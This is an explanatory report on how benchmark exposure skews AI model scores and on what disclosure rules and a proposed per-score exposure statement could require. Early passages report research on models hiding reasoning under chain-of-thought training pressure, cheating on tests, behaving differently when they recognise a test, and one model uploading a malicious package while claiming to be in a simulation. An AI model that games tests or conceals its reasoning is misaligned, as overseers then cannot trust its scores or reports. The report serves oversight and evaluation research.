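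Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. Its remaining doubt is about rare events, because OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning had changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected cases. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which is Redwood Research's rough guess, that would still amount to 1.5 billion tokens of training pressure. This might have taught the model not to write about one particular bad intention, such as seeking power, while leaving the rest of its reasoning as informative as before. Redwood Research put the chance of something like this at about 3%. The total amount of training is commercially sensitive, so outsiders know the percentage affected but not the number of tokens.

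The developers could have looked for these errors earlier. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received. This check would almost certainly find an exposed episode if 8% of episodes exposed the reasoning, but would find one only about a quarter of the time if 0.27% did. A better method for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in many finished attempts and see whether the reward changes. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, Anthropic is now hiding reasoning from graders by default and adding alarms to detect leaks.

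Training may change a measured behaviour even when the reward never depends on it directly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained in simple environments where they could complete a task by cheating. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning the cheating in its final answer, it also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, which was never penalised. Rohin Shah commented that the study used only one task and that the cheating needed little or no reasoning, so a larger model on harder tasks might respond differently.

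The effect may also pass from one model to the next, because developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones. A statement that no grader saw the new model's reasoning would then be true but incomplete. The developer would also have to report the reward exposure of any earlier model whose output it used in training.

### A model that can recognise a test

Tuning can produce a climate model that matches the past for the wrong reasons, but the model follows the same equations whether or not anyone compares its output with observations, because none of its inputs reveal the comparison. A language model's input includes the whole text of a test, which often contains clues that it is a test, such as an artificial scenario or a visible marking program. The model may respond to those clues as well as to the task.

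A copy of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to pursue reward cheated on impossible coding tasks more often than the original model. But when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for reward hacking, the copy cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that the test rewarded honesty. The same change made no significant difference to the original model, so this sensitivity seems to have come from the extra reinforcement learning. The experiment covers only one deliberately altered model and does not show how large the effect is in models that companies release.

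A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, which makes recognition hard to measure. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers found signs in Mythos Preview's internal workings that it took the situation for a test in about 29% of transcripts but did not say so in writing. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, as reported in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did, but results from another measure suggested the opposite. Anthropic thought those results were wrong.

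A model can also write that it is in a test when it is not. During a security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers around the world install software. Its reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet, and judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. The model still took offensive actions when the researchers altered the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, so its written claim to be in a simulation was a poor guide to what it would do outside one.

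Disclosure can help with part of this problem. A developer can report how often a model showed signs of recognising a particular test, how the developer looked for those signs, and how the score changed when it removed the clues. It can also say whether the model earned reward in environments that resembled the test. But these disclosures don't establish how the model behaves in ordinary use. Even if a developer kept a test out of training, selection and reward, the published score might apply only when the model recognises a test. The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw in early trials of Mythos Preview appeared when its own staff used the model for complex work, not in its tests.

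## What AI developers are asked to report today

A developer could answer many questions about exposure from its own logs, but current rules mostly require it to document other things. The European Union (EU) rules are meant to help regulators and business customers understand the models they deal with, while those in California and New York are meant to give warning of catastrophic risks. A developer can meet either aim with a long account of its data and tests, and readers may still be unable to tell whether the training data included the tests.

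### The European documentation form

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 53 of the Act, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires a developer to document the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The developer must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. It must also give some information to companies that build the model into their own products.

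These duties began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them for new models from 2 August 2026 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's Transparency Chapter contains a Model Documentation Form. Signatories must have all the information listed in the form ready when they release a model in the EU, and must keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after the release.

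The form resembles the compulsory record that climate modellers complete for CMIP7. It has fields for the model's name, release date, architecture and size, which are easy to state and mostly easy to check. It has no field for benchmark scores, so a developer has no obvious place to explain how it used a benchmark, though some other fields come close.

The developer ticks boxes for the sources of its training data, such as web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from other companies, user data and synthetic data. It then describes in about 300 words how it obtained and selected the data, and gives the amount to two significant figures. The form's example is 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. A benchmark with 500 problems of 1,000 tokens each would make up one part in 30 million of that, so including it would not change the reported figure. The developer must also describe any methods it used to detect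 unsuitable data sources. The examples given are illegal content, abusive images and personal data, and nothing prompts the developer to mention test answers.

The form's closest field to selection exposure is "validation data", which in machine learning usually means data that developers keep out of training and use to compare versions of a model. By that definition, a developer that chose its final version by its score on a public benchmark used that benchmark as validation data. But the form requires only a general description of the data's scope, such as its subject areas and languages, in about 200 words that must also cover the training and testing data. "Questions in mathematics and programming, mostly in English" would be a fair answer without identifying the benchmark.

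On reward, the developer describes its training methods and what it designed the model to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words. The sample answer mentions training on "a dataset of human preferences". A developer could similarly answer that it rewarded the model for passing software tests, without saying whether those tests were SWE-bench's or its own.

### Who sees the European answers

The form marks who may see each field. Companies that build on the model can see the boxes for data sources and a general description of how the developer cleaned and filtered the data. Only authorities can see the fields on training methods, how the developer selected its data, and the scope of its validation data, and they must request them. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items that are strictly necessary for the authority's work. The officials who receive the answers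 must protect trade secrets.

*Annex XII* of the EU's AI Act sets out the minimum that a developer must tell companies building on its model. It includes the type and origin of the data "used for training, testing and validation", but not evaluation results. Business customers therefore have no right under the annex to the scores, which they usually find in the developer's own announcements.

Under the Code, customers can request further information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well, and a signatory must normally reply within 14 days. A company choosing a model to repair software could argue that it needs to know how many SWE-bench tasks were in the training data, because the score is misleading without that. This seems a reasonable reading of the Code, but the developer could refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, and any reply would go only to that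 customer. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

The Act also requires developers to publish a separate summary of the model's training content, following a template from the AI Office. The form takes its data categories from the same template. These categories are broad, so a summary could disclose that a developer used public datasets without naming a small benchmark among them. The summary also describes only what went into training, so it would not explain how a developer chose between finished versions.

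The Act adds duties for models it classes as posing systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Code covers these duties in its Safety and Security Chapter, which mainly concerns dangerous capabilities and safeguards, not the scores developers use to advertise a model. The duties in the Transparency Chapter do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk.

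### California and New York

California requires developers to publish more information than the EU does, under two separate laws. Since 1 January 2026, the older law, summarised in Plural Policy's digest of a later bill, has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation of their training data on their websites. It covers systems released to Californians since 2022, so it applies to far more developers than the rules for the most advanced models.

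The later bill became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)* records that it also took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier" developers, which make the most capable models. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, these developers must publish reports that summarise a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessment results, any outside evaluations and the steps taken to reduce risk. They also submit regular summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. Nothing in that list covers how a developer used a benchmark while building the model.

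A reader in California can find a description of a model's training data in one place and a summary of its capabilities in another. Neither disclosure rule requires the developer to check whether a test was in the training data.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, a news summary that draws on several law firms' analyses, lists the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses among the contents of the public report, all of which again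 describe the finished model.

New York may eventually require more of AI developers than California does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some of the act's provisions as a marked departure from California's law and notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules. Whether the office could use that power to ask about benchmarks would depend on how it interprets the power. A question about benchmark exposure would at least be specific, and Hochul thought the original bill was not specific enough.

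### What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers sometimes report a model's exposure to benchmark data although no rule requires it, usually in a system card, the report that they publish with a new model. The most precise example is a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The card originally stated that the only data from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, that the company had used in training was the public training set. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic corrected this to say that it had mixed the public training and test sets, divided them again, and trained on part of the result.

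The correction mattered because one of the card's charts had shown scores on the public test set. Some of those puzzles had been in the training data, so the chart partly measured how well the model had learned them. Anthropic replaced the scores with results on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, which it had not trained on, and listed the correction at the front of the card, where readers could see what had changed. The error also shows how easily a developer can be wrong about which test data its model has seen, even for a benchmark it deliberately trained on.

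The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, went further. *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the card's chapter on capabilities, reports that Anthropic examined three benchmarks for contamination, meaning test material in the training data. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, and explained that it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. Without that explanation, readers might have wondered whether the score was poor. They still have to take the reason on trust.

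For SWE-bench, Anthropic kept the scores and tested how far they depended on memorization. A companion page, *SWE-bench*, explains that an auditor based on Claude rated each result between 0 and 1 for signs of memorization. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the tasks rated above a cut-off, and repeated this with stricter and looser cut-offs. The new model still improved on earlier models at every cut-off. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the new model had only memorized more answers. A search of the training data would be more conclusive, since the auditor could miss answers that the model had memorized but worded differently.

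On selection exposure, the same summary reports that Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench scores over five trials, all at the highest reasoning effort. On the multimodal version of the benchmark, which includes screenshots, the average was 59.0% and individual trials ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. Publishing only the best trial would have added 2.4 points. Averaging prevents this overstatement, but it does not show how many versions of the model Anthropic had scored before it chose the one it released.

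A developer can also report exposure in a way that helps with one comparison but not another. In a note to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench tasks as possibly memorized, and that with those tasks excluded, "Opus 4.7's margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds". *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, a personal blog post that quotes the note, objects that Anthropic still headlined a SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3% without identifying the flagged tasks or giving the score without them.

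Opus 4.6 had scored 53.4% on the same benchmark, 10.9 points below Opus 4.7. Anthropic's note did not give the share of tasks that its checks flagged, but suppose it was 20% and both models had solved all of those tasks from memory. On the remaining tasks, Opus 4.7 would have scored 55.4% and Opus 4.6 would have scored 41.8%. The margin would have grown to 13.6 points, so the note would have been true, but Opus 4.7's score would have been almost nine points lower. Customers could rely on the note when deciding whether to upgrade from Opus 4.6, but not when comparing Opus 4.7 with another company's model.

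OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within about two weeks of Opus 4.7 and also cited SWE-bench Pro. According to the same blog post, OpenAI raised the problem of memorization in its release notes but did not disclose whether GPT-5.5 showed signs of it. Readers therefore could not adjust the model's score for memorization.

The main disclosures of reward exposure are Anthropic's statement about its behaviour tests and the figures on graders that saw a model's reasoning. Both concern safety evidence, and neither shows a customer whether the model was rewarded on tasks resembling the programming benchmark in the announcement.

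By November 2026 newer models had replaced all of these. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide for programmers, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. It gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, as 74.2%, and advises readers to treat such figures as the companies' claims, not as independent tests. It also gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, well after the benchmark appeared in early 2025. Readers of a guide like this would have to consult the system card for anything beyond the score and perhaps the cutoff.

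### No company passed the index's question on overlap

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. No company earned the point for one of the new questions, on whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the data it uses to evaluate the model's capabilities.

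This includes IBM, which scored 95 out of 100, the highest total in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. The researchers are unlikely to have overlooked a disclosure, because seven companies wrote their own reports and all 13 could respond to their initial scores before the researchers finalised them. On average, each company clarified or updated about 19 answers, which raised its total by nearly 10 points. Any of them could have supplied a figure for overlap then.

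The index assessed each company's main model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so its result predates the contamination checks on Mythos Preview. Those checks might have come closer to earning the point. They covered three benchmarks and looked for signs of memorization in the model's output, whereas the index requires a direct measurement of the overlap between training data and benchmarks.

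None of the index's 100 questions is about how a developer used benchmark scores to choose between versions. The closest question to reward exposure is whether the company lists the capabilities it specifically optimised during post-training, the stages after pretraining. A company could earn that point by listing "software repair" without revealing that it had rewarded the model for solving SWE-bench tasks.

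Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% of the 19 approached in 2024 to 30% of the 23 approached in 2025, though the different number of companies makes this comparison imperfect too.

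### Why selection exposure is almost absent

The table compares the rules with the voluntary disclosures. "Not listed" means the summaries cited above do not include the item among the required contents.

| Rule or disclosure | Training exposure | Selection exposure | Reward exposure | Who sees it, and since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Types and sources of data, with no comparison to benchmarks | General description of validation data | What the developer designed the model to optimise for | Authorities on request; business customers see some data fields; August 2025 |
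| EU summary of training content | Summary of the data | Outside its subject | Outside its subject | Public; August 2025 |
| California's training-data law | Documentation of the data | Outside its subject | Outside its subject | Public; January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Public, with risk summaries for the state; January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Public; January 2027 |
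| Transparency index | Overlap with tests, which no company adequately disclosed | No question | Capabilities optimised in post-training | Public and voluntary; December 2025 |
| Anthropic's correction for Opus 4.5 | Names the ARC-AGI-1 sets used in training | Not addressed | Not addressed | Public; November 2025 |
| Anthropic's reports on Mythos Preview | Memorization checks on SWE-bench; MMMU-Pro left out | Scores averaged over five trials | No copies of its behaviour tests used in training | Public; April 2026 |
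| Anthropic's note on Opus 4.7 | Some SWE-bench tasks flagged, number not given | Not addressed | Not addressed | Public; 2026 |

The training exposure column is the fullest, probably because many people care about training data for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores. Writers and publishers want to know whether a company used their work, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Lawmakers had reasons to require records of training data long before anyone proposed using them to interpret scores, and those records are organised by source rather than by benchmark.

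Outsiders can also find some evidence of training exposure, for instance by asking a model to recite the fix for a SWE-bench task. Because anyone can run such a test, a company has a reason to run it first and publish an explanation. LMArena could see how many private models each company had entered, because the companies tested them on its website. But when a developer runs a benchmark on its own computers, outsiders can't count the versions it scored before a release, so without outside pressure it has little reason to report the number.

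The European form has gaps because it is meant to collect in one place the information that particular articles and annexes of the AI Act require. Annex XII, for example, does not mention overlap between tests and training data. The drafters are unlikely to have overlooked the subject, since Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair of the group that wrote the Transparency Chapter, also helps run the index, which added its question on overlap in the same year.

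### Reasons for saying less

Companies seldom explain why they do not disclose a particular exposure, but some told the index's researchers why they would not submit a report at all. One did not regard itself as an AI developer, another thought this type of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

The index's own results are evidence against the second reason. Its three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and the four business-focused developers, as a group, scored well above the rest. Business customers may have more use for an exposure record than other readers, since they often choose a model by its scores and then rely on it in their own products.

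Trade secrecy is a more serious objection, and European law accepts it as a ground for limiting what developers tell their customers. A rival could learn a lot from a detailed description of a company's training data or of the tasks for which it rewarded a model, but almost nothing from being told that 3% of a public benchmark's questions were in the data. The number of versions a developer scored falls in between, because a rival could get some idea from it of how the company searches for improvements.

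The third company's reason deserves some weight, since climate modellers also had too little time for documentation. Searching trillions of words for every benchmark in an announcement takes a lot of work, and so does tracing the origin of tasks bought from other firms. But developers already have some of the missing information. Anthropic had checked Opus 4.7 for memorized SWE-bench tasks before it wrote its note, so it could have reported the number it flagged in one more sentence.

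## What an exposure statement for an AI score would contain

An exposure statement is a developer's record of how a benchmark influenced a model's training, selection and reward, attached to the score the developer publishes. The tuning entries in the CMIP6 form are a reasonable starting point because climate modellers have already tried answering them. They need changes because an AI developer may train on hundreds of test questions by accident, whereas a climate modeller chooses a few targets deliberately.

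### The entries

| Entry | What the developer writes | Closest CMIP6 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and version | The exact benchmark, task set and model behind the score | Model name, and the names in the lists of tuning metrics |
| Training exposure | The share of tasks in the training data, with or without answers, and how it checked | Lists of global, regional and trend metrics used in tuning |
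| Versions compared | How many versions, prompts and settings it scored on the benchmark, and whether it chose by the result | None; the nearest is the request to describe any struggle with a parameter |
| Closeness to reward | Whether the reward shared the benchmark's tasks, grader or format, or only the skill | General description of the main targets and their weights |
| Parent models | Every model whose weights or output it used, with that model's exposure | Optional names of the model's CMIP3 and CMIP5 parents |
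| Test setup | Harness, tools, reasoning effort, attempts and internet access | A separate record of how far each run followed the experiment's rules |
| Nearest unexposed test | The score on the most similar test that it kept out of training, selection and reward | None |
| "Unknown", with a reason | Allowed in any entry | "Unknown" as a choice in some multiple-choice entries |

A climate group fills in one form for a whole model, and readers search its lists for the observation they care about. An AI developer would need one statement per score, because exposure differs widely between benchmarks. The statement has to identify the task set and the model exactly, to avoid ambiguity like that around o3's training puzzles and Llama 4 Maverick's Arena score.

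Readers can't interpret a figure for training exposure well without knowing how it was measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that no single method covers every kind of contamination and that a benchmark that passes a check today may appear in a later web crawl. The developer should therefore describe how it searched its training data, and give the share of benchmark tasks it found there and the data's cutoff date.

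The CMIP6 form has no question about how many versions a group tried, but an exposure statement should give that number, even if no test question has leaked. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that when many developers try to improve on a popular benchmark, they gradually settle on techniques that suit it, which has much the same effect as contamination.

For the entry on reward, a general description like the one in the CMIP6 form would be as vague as the answers the European form allows. It would be harder for developers to give a vague answer if they had to choose between the benchmark's tasks, its grader, its format and the underlying skill.

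The ES-DOC form has optional entries for a climate model's CMIP3 and CMIP5 parents, but modelling groups give only the parents' names. An AI developer would also state each parent's exposure to the same benchmark, because a language model can inherit that exposure. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), this can happen even with benchmarks that have restricted access.

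CMIP sets the conditions of its experiments, so modelling groups need to report only where they departed from them. AI companies choose their own test conditions, so they have to describe the whole setup. That description would also cover exposure during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes models that use tools to find the answers on the web or in files left in the test environment. Keeping the benchmark out of training does not prevent this, so the developer should state whether the model had internet access and whether anyone checked the logs for answers it had looked up.

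Readers of a climate modelling paper can often infer from the list of tuning targets which observations are unexposed, as in the ICON-A study. Because readers of an AI score have no complete list, the developer has to supply the comparison.

The last change concerns missing answers. In the CMIP6 form, a group can choose "Unknown" or "None" for the software that connects its atmosphere and ocean models, but the six tuning entries do not offer these options. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" if the reporter gives one of three reasons: nobody could verify the answer, nobody checked, or the answer is confidential. A developer holds its own training data, so it can seldom claim that they are unverifiable, but it can reasonably say so of another company's model. Readers should be most wary of "confidential", because a company has more reason to withhold a bad answer than a good one.

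### A filled-in example

The model, benchmarks and numbers below are invented. A company releases a model called Alder-3 and announces that it scores 82% on RepairTest, a public set of 500 software faults, and 58% on LeaseTest, a set of 400 questions about commercial leases.

| Entry | RepairTest: 82% | LeaseTest: 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and version | Second edition, all 500 tasks; Alder-3 as released | First edition, all 400 tasks; Alder-3 as released |
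| Training exposure | 90 tasks (18%), with answers. Searched all training text for matching 50-character pieces. Paraphrases: unknown, not checked | None. An outside firm wrote the tasks after the training data ended and kept them private |
| Versions compared | 27 saved copies; the company released the highest scorer | 1 |
| Closeness to reward | Same grader, on different tasks | Same skill only |
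| Parent models | Another company's model wrote some training examples. Its exposure: unknown, unverifiable | The same model, which is older than the tasks |
| Test setup | Company's own harness, highest reasoning effort, one attempt, no internet | Outside firm's harness, default effort, one attempt, no internet |
| Nearest unexposed test | 61% on 120 new repair tasks, written and marked by an outside firm | This test |

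A reader who saw only the announcement would expect Alder-3 to fix about four in five software faults. The statement gives reasons to expect less. If the model solved all 90 exposed tasks from memory, its success rate on the other 410 was (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 78%. Luck in picking the best of 27 copies probably added another 2 to 4 points, which leaves 74% to 76%.

No formula corrects for the shared grader, and the company did not look for paraphrases. The new repair tasks avoid both problems. Alder-3 solved 73 of the 120, or 61%, with a margin of error of about 9 points because there are so few tasks. Even the top of that range, 70%, is below 74%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Paraphrased copies, the other company's model or faults in the grader may have raised the RepairTest score, or the new tasks may be harder. Someone could check whether they are harder by running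 an older model, trained before RepairTest existed, on both sets. Until then, 61% is the better guide for a customer whose software is also new to the model.

The LeaseTest score needs no such deductions. Its margin of error is about 5 points, so the reader can expect a success rate of 53% to 63% on similar questions. No exposure statement can settle the remaining doubt, which is whether the customer's leases resemble those in the test.

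Alder-3's announced score was 24 points higher for repairing software than for reading leases. On unexposed tasks, the gap is 3 points, well within the margin of error. A customer who had planned to check the model's work on leases but trust its repairs should probably check both.

### What earlier proposals include

Developers could put this information in several existing kinds of document. The most familiar is the model card, a short description that accompanies a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed it so that buyers and regulators could compare models. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal had nine sections, including one for training data and another for evaluation data. A developer could complete both without stating whether the data overlapped. That omission probably mattered less for the two example models, which detected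 smiles and toxic comments, than for a model trained on much of the web.

Model cards have become common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Developers are evidently willing to fill in such a document, at least when it is short and may attract users.

Researchers, rather than the companies selling models, have usually written reports on contamination. *LeakScale* (2026), a study of how exposure affects scores, cites one that Yucheng Li and colleagues published in 2024. A newer design, the Contamination Transparency Card, divides overlap into four levels: exact copies, altered wording, the same meaning, and the same type of task. Angulo and colleagues note that the card describes a benchmark at its release. It therefore cannot record what happened when a company later trained a particular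 model.

STREAM is a reporting standard for individual results from tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts, some from leading AI companies. Its checklist covers the exact model version, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the margin of error, which make up most of the test setup entry. The checklist has no question about training, selection or reward exposure, though exposure matters for dangerous abilities too, because a model that has memorized the answers may look more dangerous than it is.

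It is less clear whether developers have adopted STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three companies' reports with STREAM, but all three reports predate the standard.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), one of two separate projects with nearly the same name, proposes a one-page summary of a model's scores. The summary lists the benchmark, metric and style of prompt for each score but has no entry on exposure. The researchers filled in cards for three models themselves from public documents, and marked many cells "N.A". For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not find the metric for any of the 13 scores. They describe the format as preliminary and have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

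*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of adoption by collecting results automatically, so developers do not have to fill in anything. Its website covers 5,816 models and about 100,000 results. The underlying framework includes a group of items on "contamination, gaming & awareness". But software can collect only what somebody has published, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded from the site most decisions that leave no public trace. These usually include the number of versions a developer scored.

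The closest match is the form that Angulo and colleagues published in August 2026. For a single score, the reporter marks each of five routes to the answers as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The routes are the test items themselves, the documents their writers drew on, later events that revealed the answers, practice on the same pattern of question, and discovery during the test. The form also covers the setup, results for subgroups of tasks, and whether anyone can generate fresh tasks. It has no entry for the number of versions compared or for reward, so the company behind Alder-3 could complete it without disclosing the 27 copies or the shared grader.

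Angulo and colleagues also had two outsiders read 38 published documents for the same information. Only 5% of the documents fully reported a check for leaked test items, and none of the 12 system cards in the set mentioned one. The readers examined only the first capability score in each document, so this result is consistent with Anthropic's disclosures about SWE-bench, but it suggests that such disclosures are rare for a typical score. Nobody has yet studied how easily developers can complete the form.

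| Proposal | What it describes | Entries it shares with an exposure statement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | A model | Model version, metrics, training data, evaluation data | No comparison of the two kinds of data |
| Contamination Transparency Card | A benchmark at release | Degree of overlap with training data | Not tied to a score |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological test results | Model version, test setup | Exposure of any kind |
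| EvalCards | A model's scores | Benchmark, metric, prompting | Exposure of any kind |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results from many sources | Metric, test setup, a group of items on contamination | Depends on what developers publish |
| Form by Angulo and colleagues | One score | Training exposure, test setup, "unknown" with a reason | Versions compared, reward |

### Cited scores or every exposed benchmark

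A developer could instead publish one list of every benchmark that influenced the model, as climate groups were supposed to do with their targets. Researchers who run their own tests could then check whether a benchmark the developer never cited was in the model's training data.

For training exposure, such a list would be too long to be useful, because a company that trains on the web would have to search its training data for almost every public benchmark. Most of that effort would go into scores that nobody quotes. If the statement covers only cited scores, the company has to check only the numbers it asks readers to rely on.

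Exposure through reward is different because a developer knows which benchmarks supplied tasks or graders for reinforcement learning, and the list is probably short. The developer could publish one list for the whole model, including benchmarks whose scores it did not cite.

If the statement covers only cited scores, a company could avoid an embarrassing statement by leaving out the score. *BetterBench* (2024) observes that developers already report whichever benchmarks they like without giving a reason. Readers would benefit if companies replaced exposed benchmarks with cleaner ones, but would be worse off if companies only published fewer scores. A list of the other benchmarks the company ran on the released model would take little effort and let readers tell which had happened.

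### Fixed categories or free text

Free text lets a developer explain something that the form's designers did not foresee. The most revealing question in the CMIP6 form, about struggles with a parameter, would be hard to turn into checkboxes. But readers often disagree about whether a paragraph answers a question. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, two readers using the same manual gave the same rating only 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when the researchers stopped distinguishing partial reports from full ones, so some of the disagreement was about how much detail was enough.

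Fixed categories largely remove that problem, and software can compare them across companies. But people can tick a box without giving any evidence. Angulo and colleagues warn that someone could write "controlled" for each of their five routes without evidence, and that a form people fill in as a ritual would be worse than no form.

Each entry in an exposure statement could combine the two, with a category or number and a sentence on how the developer knows it. An entry such as "18%, with answers, from a search for matching 50-character pieces" is short enough to compare and specific enough for an expert to criticise. A final free-text box could hold anything else.

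### Which entries to make compulsory

The CMIP6 form required the predictable entry on energy balance but left the more useful list of trends optional. An exposure statement should instead leave predictable entries optional and require those where developers' answers are likely to differ and would change how a reader uses the score. The entries on versions compared and closeness to reward both meet these conditions, and they are the two that the published proposals omit.

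Reuel and colleagues instead make every field optional, arguing that a partly completed record is still useful and that long forms have put people off before. That is sensible for a site that gathers other people's results, but less convincing for a developer describing its own test. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outsiders had published 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had published none, although they must have known their settings.

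All seven entries could therefore be compulsory, provided that "none" and "unknown" with a reason count as answers. Allowing these answers matters most for the nearest unexposed test, because a suitable one may not exist. A company that writes "none" there at least tells readers that it has no clean comparison.

The burden is still a fair concern. The main CMIP6 form has 42 compulsory entries for a whole model, while an announcement with 20 scores would need 140 answers. Many of those answers would be repeated, since the parent models and search method would be the same for many scores. The developer's logs should contain the setup and the number of versions. A company that still found the work excessive could cite fewer scores.

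## Checking the statement and getting developers to make it

The company behind Alder-3 reported comparing 27 versions, but it could have written "1" without anyone outside noticing. It could also have published no exposure statement. These statements will be accurate only if somebody has a reasonable chance of catching false entries, and developers will commonly publish them only if leaving one out is worse for them than providing it.

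### Why climate groups have more reason to comply

Public money pays for most climate modelling, and a centre's simulations are most useful when scientists can compare them with other centres' simulations. The groups share one archive, which for CMIP7 accepts data only from models that have the basic record. Hassell and Levavasseur included that rule in their first draft in June 2024, while they were still asking modellers to comment on the entries, so groups had almost two years to prepare before the archive was ready for their data.

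CMIP6 relied on goodwill, and only 26% of its model documentation was complete, even though few groups had anything to sell. AI companies have stronger reasons not to disclose. Suppose two companies sell models that fix 74% of new software faults, and both advertise 80% on a public test. If only one attaches a statement from which readers can work out the 74%, its model looks six points worse than an equally good rival. Neither company wants to go first, although neither would be at a disadvantage if both attached a statement.

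Sceptical readers could give developers a reason to disclose by treating silence as a sign that a model was exposed to the test. A company whose model had not been exposed would then gain by saying so, and its rivals would have to follow. There is little sign of this so far, since no company earned the 2025 transparency index's point for reporting overlap between training data and tests.

### Who could turn away an undocumented score

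CMIP's rule works because every group wants its data in the archive, no other archive would serve as well, and somebody checks the record first. No organisation has that much control over AI scores, but several have some.

The owner of a private benchmark comes closest to being able to require a statement. Only ARC Prize can run the test on its unpublished puzzles, so it could refuse to publish a company's result until the company completes a statement. The owner of a public benchmark has much less power, because anyone can download the tasks, run them and announce a score. Some owners also depend on the companies that would have to make the statements. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding.

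Leaderboards can leave out a score that has no exposure statement, or they can label it. Leaving out the best-known models would drive away visitors, and the companies could advertise their rank on another site. Labels are easier to sustain. LMArena has promised to mark some scores "provisional", and a site could just as easily print "no exposure statement" beside a score.

Regulators can go beyond refusing a listing and prohibit a model's development or use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a rule much like CMIP's. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million.

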